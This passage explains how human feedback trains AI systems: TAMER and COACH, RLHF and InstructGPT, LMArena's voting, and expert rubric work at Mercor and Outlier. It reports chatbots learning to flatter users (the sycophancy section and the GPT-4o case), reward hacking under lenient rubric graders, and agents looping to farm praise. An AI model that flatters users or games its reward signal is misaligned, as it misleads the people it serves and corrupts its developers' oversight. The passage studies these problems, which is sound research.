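3. It adds up the trainer's key presses since the last step to get her feedback, *h*.
4. If *h* is zero, it changes nothing, because she may have looked away or be satisfied already. Otherwise it subtracts its prediction from *h* and adjusts *H* to reduce the error.

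The Tetris agent described each possible placement of a piece by a list of numbers, called features. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results to get *H*. A simplified version might use two features, the number of new holes (weight −0.1) and the rise in the tallest column (weight −0.3). Placement A leaves two new holes and doesn't raise the tallest column, so *H* is 2 × −0.1 = −0.2. Placement B leaves no new holes but raises the tallest column by one row, so *H* is −0.3. The agent picks A because its *H* is higher, and the trainer presses the negative key once.

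The feedback is −1 and the prediction was −0.2, so the error is −0.8. Each weight changes by the step size (0.1 here) times the error times the feature's value. The weight for holes changes by 0.1 × −0.8 × 2 = −0.16 and becomes −0.26. The other weight stays the same, because the tallest column did not rise. If the same choice comes up again, A scores −0.52 and B still scores −0.3, so the agent picks B. The one key press also lowers the score of every future placement that leaves holes.

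The agent always takes the action it predicts will earn the most reward from the trainer. Knox and Stone found that it did not need to experiment at random, because a trainer who keeps punishing a bad action eventually lowers that action's predicted reward below another's, and the agent then tries the other one.

A Tetris piece took more than a second to fall, so the trainer could comment on each placement separately. Faster tasks need an extra step, because people take a moment to react. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to get up a steep hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press was a response to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. The latest action therefore gets none of the credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The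 agent averages the features of these actions using the same percentages and updates the weights as before.

Nine people, at least a quarter of whom could not program, trained agents to play Tetris. According to the instructions on Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site* (2009), practice took about 10 minutes and the real session about 15. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best comparable program that learned without a trainer had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs eventually did far better. One cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but only after 3,000 games, and it showed no sign of learning in the first 500.

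The trainers had already practised on two earlier agents, so a beginner might do worse. Most stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. A trainer's patience and judgment therefore limit what an agent can learn. But technical knowledge hardly mattered in Mountain Car, where the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

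### Why praise is not an ordinary reward

An agent that treats the trainer's feedback as a reward and maximises the total may fail to learn the task. Suppose a trainer is teaching a virtual dog to walk to a goal four squares away. She gives it 1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away from it. If the dog walks straight there, it earns 4 and the exercise ends. If it keeps stepping forward and back, it earns 0.5 every two steps and has 4.5 after 18 steps, with no limit on the total. Unless the program discounts later rewards heavily, it will learn to keep stepping back and forth instead of going to the goal.

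*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier experiments had often produced such loops. A trainer could prevent this one by scolding at least as strongly as she praised, but Sophie's players tended to do the opposite. TAMER avoids the loop because it considers only the feedback for the next action and doesn't add up future praise. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says the central theoretical contribution of this research is the recognition that human feedback is not a standard reward.

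### COACH: better or worse than usual

TAMER still assumes that an action deserves about the same feedback whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested something similar on Mechanical Turk. They asked workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest path without walking through certain squares. After each step, workers moved a slider that ran from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

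The dog was not really learning. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was too long. On average, workers praised the first step of that route if their dog had previously behaved badly (9.8), but punished it if the dog had behaved passably (−18.3) or well (−10.8).

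MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity called the *advantage*:

*A*(*s*,*a*) = *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*)

*V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can expect from state *s* if it behaves as it usually does, so the advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behavior. Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the passable one 6 and the good one 10. The passable route then has an advantage of about 4 for a dog that nearly always takes the bad route, and about −4 for a dog that nearly always takes the good one.

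The experiment supports this only in part. Dogs that kept repeating a passable route had an advantage of about zero, yet they got the lowest average score. The difference between their scores and those of the good dogs was not statistically significant. Perhaps people lost patience with dogs that made no progress.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the number given. It doesn't predict the feedback. If people's feedback equals the advantage on average, the agent will settle on a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer can also praise a good action less and less as it becomes routine without making the agent unlearn it.

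That last point caused trouble for TAMER when MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to stay put whenever it saw a ball. They first rewarded staying with many rapid presses, and later with a single one. The single press was a smaller reward than TAMER had predicted, so its estimate for staying fell below its estimate for moving forward, and the robot drove off right after being praised for staying. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

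COACH learned five behaviours on this robot, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget them. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew which techniques COACH was designed to use, so we can't conclude that an ordinary person would do as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

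### What makes trainers keep going

Trainers tend to give plenty of feedback at first and little later on. The advantage may explain part of this decline, since an agent that has learned a task no longer does better than usual, but people also get tired or bored. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tested whether a change to the screen would keep people involved.

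They recruited people online to train a Tetris agent as often as they liked for a week, and analysed 51 of them. One group saw the standard game. A second group also saw a bar graph of the lines the agent had cleared in each game. The third saw a graph of its uncertainty, which was high when the board looked unlike any on which the agent had received feedback. All three groups trained the same kind of agent, and chance decided who saw what. This is how they compared, with the standard group's feedback and time set to 1:

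| What trainers saw | Feedback given | Time spent | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Agent's performance | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1,242 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 4.9 | 2.3 | 645 |

Both graphs got people to train for longer and give more feedback. The agents trained by the group that gave the most feedback cleared the fewest lines, although the differences were not statistically significant.

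Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a saying from management, "you get what you measure". The uncertainty bar shrank whenever a trainer pressed a key, right or wrong. Trainers could therefore lower it without teaching the agent anything useful, and those who saw this bar did give feedback on a wider range of boards, including some where feedback probably taught the agent little. The performance bar grew only when the agent played better.

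For the study of motives, the most interesting result is that a graph can get people to put in much more effort without any extra reward. According to self-determination theory, the graphs may have satisfied a need for competence by letting people see that they were having an effect. But the uncertainty group apparently got this satisfaction from an effect that didn't help the agent. A company that counts how much feedback its users give could easily mistake this kind of feedback for good teaching.

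Competition can also keep trainers involved. Li, Hung and colleagues ran a follow-up with 85 people, using a social network to make trainers compete. In *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016) conclude from this line of work that telling trainers how they compare with others can greatly affect their engagement. An earlier team that included Knox and Stone made the agent play badly on purpose whenever feedback became scarce. People gave feedback more often, but their agents ended up performing worse than normal ones.

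### Live teaching in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly confirm that people's feedback leans positive and that more of it is not necessarily better. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026) had 44 people sort crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a robot moved around them. One group could give the robot a thumbs up or down whenever they wanted, based on whether it had kept enough distance from others. The other group had to rate it after every third crate.

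People who had to answer at scheduled times gave about nine ratings each, 93% of them positive on average. Those who chose when to answer gave about five, 78% of them positive. The voluntary ratings were more informative, because they matched much more closely how safe people later said they had felt. This may be because people speak up when something bothers them, whereas scheduled questions often come when nothing is wrong.

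The lean toward positive feedback is less striking here than in Sophie's Kitchen, because the robot always stopped a metre away from people, so "enough distance" was usually a fair answer, and because the scheduled question came just as the robot had finished a delivery. The robot also wasn't learning from the ratings, so participants never saw their feedback change anything. When people can choose when to respond, some may never respond, and Coroiu and colleagues excluded four participants for this reason.

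Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked at feedback from 50 people who had each guided agents through three video games for five to ten minutes per game. The participants gave quite different scores to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen think people's standards shift during a session, so that wandering around a maze gets approval early on and disapproval later. The dog experiment makes this plausible, but lapses of attention could produce much the same inconsistency.

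Ji and Chen's remedy helps in either case. They compare only ratings given within the same five seconds, when a person's standards have had little time to change, and treat nearly equal ratings as a tie. They use these comparisons to train a reward model for each person, and the 50 models vote on which behaviour is better. The votes guide further training after the people have left. In the more complex games, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on a reward that experts wrote by hand. When Ji and Chen used one person's ratings at a time, the method beat the older approach only if that person gave good feedback.

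The agent's behavior also affects the teacher. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation (2025)*, people took over the controls when an agent was about to make a mistake. Jittery or unexpected movements were a typical source of stress, and they found the smoother agent easier to work with.

It is less clear how far these results apply to the general public. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of people training robots and found that most had fewer than 25 participants, and that even the larger samples did not represent the robots' intended users. The participants in their own study all came from the research institute where they worked. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), 10 of the 26 people who taught a robot had extensive experience of machine learning. People like this may enjoy training an agent for its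 own sake, while a warehouse worker might see it as extra work.

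## Comparing chatbot answers: OpenAI's hired raters and LMArena's voters

The trainers in Sophie's Kitchen and the Tetris experiments watched one agent and gave feedback as it acted. Nobody can do that for a chatbot that answers millions of people, so developers collect people's choices between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Some of these choices come from paid contractors, and others from volunteers who compare chatbots on a public website. Ordinary users also rate single answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

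### From a choice to a score

Take the customer with the cracked kettle again. Reply A offers her a refund, while reply B apologises at length and offers nothing. The reward model reads the complaint together with each reply and gives each reply a score, say 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a prediction:

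P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Here the difference is 1, so the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73.

When a rater chooses a reply, the training program calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, because the model gave B a lower probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. The adjustment grows with the error, which is one minus the probability the model gave to her choice. Suppose each score moves by a tenth of the error. If she picks A, the error is 0.27, so A's score rises by 0.027 and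 B's falls by the same amount. If she picks B, the error is 0.73, so B's score rises by 0.073 and A's falls by the same amount. The adjustment also changes the scores of similar replies, so after thousands of comparisons the model can score replies that nobody has judged.

The formula gives each reply a single score for all raters. If half the raters strongly prefer short replies and half strongly prefer long ones, the model will learn to score both the same, as if nobody cared about length.

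### Backflips and InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern version of this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People without technical training watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices. A backflip is hard to demonstrate and hard to describe in a reward rule, but most people can see which of two attempts looks more like one.

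Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model). Contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts. Most of these prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, who saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could use their data for training. Ranking saves time because putting four answers in order produces six comparisons, and ordering nine produces 36.

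In the last stage, the model answered about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and reinforcement learning made answers with high scores more likely. A model trained this way can drift towards odd text that the reward model scores highly but no person would like. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model trained on demonstrations:

reward = score − *β* × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

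OpenAI set *β* to 0.02. If an answer scores 1.2 and has become 100 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.02 × 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), or about 0.09, and the reward is about 1.11.

In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. They even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question.

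Developers have since replaced parts of this process. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed how to train a chatbot without a separate reward model. Their method scores an answer by how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it, puts that score into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the chatbot directly. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles. For mathematics and programming, developers now often reward answers that pass an automatic check, and for some other work they use rubrics.

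### Forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. It wanted raters who would notice harmful text and understand what might upset different groups. It could not legally select them by demographic background, so it gave candidates a screening test. They flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also named the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time and whose replies averaged at least 6 out of 7, though it didn't apply these limits strictly.

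In its instructions, OpenAI told raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, a truthful answer points out that she didn't. These aims can conflict. Raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but OpenAI had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

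OpenAI gave its raters a screening test, detailed instructions and a chat room where researchers answered questions, but two raters still agreed only 72.6% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group, without the screening test, to check whether people who had not trained InstructGPT would like it too. They liked it about as much as the first group did and agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers had agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the disagreement probably comes more from the task than from careless contractors.

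Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and researchers. Nineteen raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Three-quarters of them were under 35, nearly all had a university degree, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups. The same 19 people said what they thought of the work:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
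|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions were clear | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| I was paid fairly | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| I'm glad I did this task | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of these 19 paid raters, 18 found their tasks enjoyable, compared with only 62% of OpenAssistant's unpaid volunteers, who answered very similar questions. Pay does not prevent people from enjoying this kind of work. The raters had varied prompts, had passed a test that showed they were good at the job, and could talk to the people who used their judgments. Self-determination theory associates these conditions with intrinsic motivation.

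But fewer than half of the contractors responded, and they were answering their client. The survey also had no questions about why they had taken the job or whether they would have done any of it unpaid. We can't learn much from it about OpenAI's other annotators either, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of abuse through Sama.

### LMArena's blind votes

Researchers at Berkeley and other universities opened a website called Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It later became LMArena, and the company that runs it now calls itself Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site works. A visitor types any question she likes, and two anonymous models answer side by side. She can continue the conversation for as long as she wants, and then presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right one is better, it's a tie, or both are bad.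 The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after she votes.

Hiding the models' names stops people from voting based on a company's reputation. The site also discards conversations that mention a model or its maker, since those voters may have known whose answers they were reading. It asks voters to compare answers because thousands of strangers would not use a scoring scale the same way. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

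LMArena does not pay its voters. According to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview with LMArena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, the company believes payment would attract people who vote for the money and so distort the ranking. The project handed out Amazon gift cards on campus at the beginning, and use then fell to about 30 people a day before it grew again. The simpler explanation for the drop is that some students had come only for the gift card, though it also looks a little like crowding out.

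Voters probably benefit mainly from free use of strong chatbots. The site offered more than 50 free models in its first year, and people ask their own questions, so they get an answer they wanted whether or not they care about the ranking. In that respect their votes are a by-product, like the labels from the ESP Game. Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a podcast interview with Angelopoulos, credits accounts and saved conversations with keeping people on the site. Saved conversations mostly help people who use LMArena as an everyday chatbot.

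Curiosity also leads people to vote. Companies test unreleased models on the site under code names, and Google's image model "Nano Banana" became famous there before its release. Chiang and colleagues saw votes jump when new models arrived. People have to vote to learn which model they have been talking to, but any of the four buttons will reveal it, so curiosity gives them no reason to choose carefully.

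Votes also jumped after updates to the ranking, which suggests that some people care which models rank highest. Arena invites visitors to join "the community shaping the public leaderboard". A single vote among millions hardly moves a model's position, so people who vote to influence the leaderboard presumably value taking part, as many do in elections. These conclusions rest on usage figures and the company's own statements, which are weaker evidence about motives than Galaxy Zoo's survey.

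### From votes to a ranking

LMArena also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but gives each model a single score instead of scoring each answer. Suppose model A beats model B in 73% of their decisive votes, and B beats C in 73% of theirs. A's score is then about 1 above B's and 2 above C's, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. A program finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes.

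LMArena picks the pairs of models for which another vote will reduce uncertainty most. This makes some pairings more frequent than others, so each vote from a frequent pairing gets less weight to keep those pairings from dominating the scores. Each score has a margin of error, and a model ranks below another only if their margins don't overlap, so several models can share first place.

The scale is a simplification. A model that writes excellent code and dull poetry will move up the ranking without changing if more programmers visit the site. LMArena reduces this problem by publishing separate rankings for subjects such as coding.

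### A business built on unpaid votes

LMArena's ranking now influences how companies launch their models and how much investors pay for those companies. In September 2025 LMArena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that uses voters' feedback to show AI developers and other businesses where a model is strong or weak. LMArena announced in January 2026 that its community had cast 50 million votes since the previous May. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that the company raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. That month the company also released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how far AI systems depart from human values in real use.

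Offering free chatbots does not guarantee such a business. Yupp, a rival, also offered free models and sold evaluations based on their use. It attracted more than 1.3 million users but closed in March 2026, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology site.

Commercial use does not appear to have driven LMArena's voters away, though Wikidata's contributors said it would put them off. The company says its community grew more than 25-fold in the year before the January announcement. The voters may mind less because they get something immediately in return. It could also be that some early volunteers, who joined when it was an academic project, have left and been outnumbered by new visitors.

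The AI developers that LMArena ranks are also its customers, which creates a conflict of interest. The company says that developers cannot pay to enter or leave the ranking, and that selling better positions would destroy the trust its business depends on. That gives the company an incentive to stay honest, but outsiders can check whether it does only if it keeps publishing votes and methods.

### Who votes, and what they reward

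LMArena's voters are self-selected. About a quarter of users write software for a living, according to Latent Space, and 77% of the early conversations were in English, so a ranking based on LMArena votes may be a poor guide for a hospital or a school. Chiang and colleagues found that votes agreed well with experts' judgments, which suggests that the voters are competent but doesn't show that they are representative.

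People may also vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. LMArena adjusts for this with a method called Style Control, which its founders discuss in Latent Space's *In the Arena*. The method adds the difference in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula as a separate term. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer ones and wins 60% of the time. The unadjusted ranking puts that model 0.41 points ahead. If length has the same effect across other pairs, the adjusted formula attributes the 0.41 points to length and ranks the models as equal. But a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and the adjustment may remove some of that credit too.

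Developers can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. It took second place, while the publicly released version ranked far lower. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Researchers from Cohere and other institutions argued more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that private testing gave some developers an unfair advantage. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points in either direction. The highest-scoring version will score about 15 points too high on average, and the company can publish that one and withdraw the others. The advantage shrinks if the site calculates the final score from votes cast after the release.

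Angelopoulos replied that the paper contained factual errors and misrepresented how often the site showed open models compared with closed ones. He also said that the site was open about preview testing and that its community loved it. This may well be true, but the testing can still favour companies that can afford to enter many secret models.

### Voters who become harder to please

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that LMArena's voters changed their standards over time, as did the people who judged the virtual dog. The study used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that period. In the fourteen pairs that voters had often judged in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

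The rise also appeared on easy English prompts and in each of the seven most common languages, so harder questions cannot explain all of it. Nor can a change in who votes, because the same voters became harsher over time, as far as network addresses can identify them. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Meeting a strong model in the previous round made no difference to how harshly people voted, so their standards apparently rose slowly as AI in general improved. They may also have become better at spotting mistakes.

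The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so the ranking remained stable. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing absolute verdicts with those people give unchanged models in the same period. Otherwise, a company could see complaints rise about a chatbot it has not changed and conclude that it had broken something.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Thumbs ratings are absolute verdicts of this kind. Most chatbot answers probably never get one, though companies rarely publish the rate. Even LMArena, which exists to collect votes, had gathered roughly one vote for every five conversations by early 2026, and some of those conversations were in a mode without voting. People who rate an answer may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so their ratings may not reflect what other users think.

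*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, October 2026) examined why these buttons work poorly. The team, which included researchers at eBay, inspected 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. It then asked 24 eBay specialists to assess some of the others and watched 13 eBay users try a new feedback form.

Some buttons are hard to find because they appear only when the user hovers over the answer or holds a finger on it. With others, it is unclear whether the user is rating a sentence, a picture or the whole product. Forms use terms such as "overactive refusal" that mean little to most people. The users often saw a thumb rating as too trivial for a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, and looked for a way to report it instead.

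Motivation is a problem even when the button is easy to find. Forms typically say that feedback will "help improve the model", which benefits the company. Some of the users doubted that anyone would read what they wrote or fix the problem. Many also said they probably wouldn't bother to attach a screenshot.

Frik and colleagues recommend visible thumbs directly below the answer, with a short label such as "Share feedback". A click should open an optional form where users can tick several common problems and add a comment. A separate link should let them report serious problems. Companies should also explain what happens to the feedback, thank people for it and tell them how they will benefit. The users preferred thumbs to a five-star scale, which one of them said had "too many shades of gray".

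This advice would probably make feedback easier to give, but the study could not show that more people would give it, because its 13 users were paid $50 each and responded to problems the researchers had asked them to imagine. Someone with a real question may ignore even the best-designed button, since rating an answer takes effort now and any improvement comes later, mostly for other people.

### How ratings can train flattery

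Appealing to users' own benefit makes sense when an AI system recommends shoes, because the buyer knows best what she likes. It is riskier when the user wants to hear that she is right. Suppose she asks a chatbot to confirm a mistaken belief. One answer agrees with her and another politely corrects her. If 60% of people in her position prefer the agreeable answer, a reward model has to score that answer 0.41 points higher to match their choices.

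Training on that score can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency. Under the penalty formula above, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/*β*). With InstructGPT's *β* of 0.02, that is a factor of several hundred million. Real training stops long before this limit, but it pushes the chatbot in the same direction. If 60% of people prefer flattery, the chatbot learns to flatter nearly everybody, including the 40% who prefer the correction.

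OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which drew partly on thumbs ratings, is the best-documented case. By OpenAI's account, users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Nobody knows how much of the update's flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

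Hired raters, by contrast, judge answers to other people's questions, so an answer that flatters the customer does not flatter them. But they have to guess what the customer meant, as Ouyang and colleagues point out. Hiring raters also doesn't entirely prevent them from favoring flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined comparisons that paid workers had made for Anthropic and found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer the workers chose.

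## Professionals paid to teach their own jobs: Mercor and Outlier

OpenAI's hired raters could usually tell which of two answers would help a customer more, but few could have judged whether a contract left a company open to a lawsuit. As chatbots took on more professional work, their developers began paying lawyers, bankers, doctors, screenwriters and scientists to write down what good work in their fields looks like.

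Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. He traces the demand for them to early 2025, when people in the industry worried that models trained on human ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code to check that it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies are paying professionals billions of dollars to write tests for this kind of work.

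AI developers mostly hire these professionals through other companies. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a jobs site where an AI system interviewed engineers, and they moved into training data because AI developers kept asking for experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients. In November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that investors had valued the company at $20 billion. Its competitors include Scale AI, which runs the platform Outlier, and Surge AI, which runs Data Annotation Tech.

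### Rubrics, ideal answers and invented offices

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit to pay for repainting. A lawyer hired to improve the chatbot might first write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. She might then write the ideal answer, which the industry calls a *golden output*. For a *reasoning trace*, she writes out every step that led her to this answer, as if the chatbot were thinking to itself, so that the chatbot can take similar steps when another tenant asks about a broken window. Other workers check her rubric or use it to grade the chatbot's answers.

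If the chatbot already handles deposits well, the developer gains little from this work. Many projects therefore ask for *stumpers*, requests that the model gets wrong. These take patience to find because models fail at unexpected tasks. A model that can answer advanced physics questions may tell a traveller to change between train lines that don't meet. Stumpers also get harder to find as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he had done steady rubric work for a year, but by late 2025 the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best.

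In the most elaborate projects, which Mercor calls *world-building*, a group of consultants, bankers or lawyers plays the staff of an imaginary office. They get email accounts, calendars and a chat app, and write a hundred or more documents for a business decision, such as whether a mining company should start building data centres. One worker described doing this for several 16-hour days. A second team then looks for tasks in the imaginary office that the model can't do, and writes rubrics and golden outputs for them.

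An agent that practises office work also needs software to practise on. Foody reports that Deeptune, a company Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose.

The range of professions keeps growing. Dzieza found listings for chefs, archivists, police sergeants and an expert in the humour of young North American teenagers. According to Moneywise, Mercor's head of operations has said the company is preparing projects for plumbing, a trade often considered safe from AI.

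### From checklist to reward

The lawyer's rubric for the deposit question might have three criteria. Suppose a grader has checked one of the chatbot's answers against them:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that landlords generally can't charge for normal wear | 5 | Yes |
| Asks where the tenant lives, since the rules differ | 3 | No |
| Tells her to request an itemised list of deductions | 2 | Yes |

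Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, turn such a table into a reward with this formula:

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

Each *w* is a weight, and each *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The chatbot's answer scores (5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.7. Dividing by the total weight puts every rubric on the same scale, however many criteria it has.

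In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each request. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the 16 answers about the deposit averaged 0.5, the one that scored 0.7 would become more likely.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the formula for rubrics that also list mistakes. An answer earns the points for a mistake by not making it. Suppose the lawyer adds a criterion with a weight of −2 for inventing a law. The answer then earns (7 + 2) / 12 = 0.75 if it doesn't invent one, and 7 / 12, or about 0.58, if it does.

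The score only approximates quality. If the grader is lenient, an answer that mentions normal wear but explains it badly will still get the five points, and training will encourage more answers like it. A lawyer can make this less likely by writing precise criteria, which is a large part of what developers pay her for. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria written for each request worked better than a fixed list of general ones, such as "the response is concise".

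Rubrics are useful even where a computer can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics that take points off a mathematical solution for a faulty step, which an automatic check of the answer would miss.

It is less clear that an expert has to write the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model in several ways on about 3,500 medical requests, then tested it on 1,000 others with rubrics written by doctors:

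| How the model learned | Test score |
|---|---|
| Copied expert answers | 20.4% |
| A grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A grader compared each answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI's rubrics were about as useful as the human ones, but only when it had a good answer to work from. Copying expert answers worked worst, so in this experiment an ideal answer was more useful as a source of criteria than as an example to imitate. If the same is true in law and banking, developers will still need experts to write good answers but could have a model write many of the rubrics.

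The result comes from one small model and one field. The AI that graded answers during training also graded the final test, which may have favoured the methods trained on its scores. Still, Scale AI sells access to human experts, so it had no obvious commercial reason to publish a finding that experts' rubrics had no advantage.

### Advertised rates and average pay

Advertised rates can be very high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing for people with a good general education, offers $50 to $60 an hour. Rates also depend heavily on the company. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, put the typical advertised rate for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents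 at $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

Mercor reportedly pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, and about 30,000 of them work on its platform. That averages about $133 each per day, whereas eight hours at $55 an hour would pay $440.

Most of the difference comes from comparing a daily sum with a weekly number of people. Dzieza reports that 30,000 people work on the platform *each week*, which means many of them earn nothing on a given day. Over seven days, $4 million a day comes to $28 million, or about $933 per person. At $55 an hour, that is about 17 hours of work, which fits the roughly 10 to 20 hours a week in Mercor's listing for generalists. The average is therefore consistent with people earning the advertised rates but working part-time.

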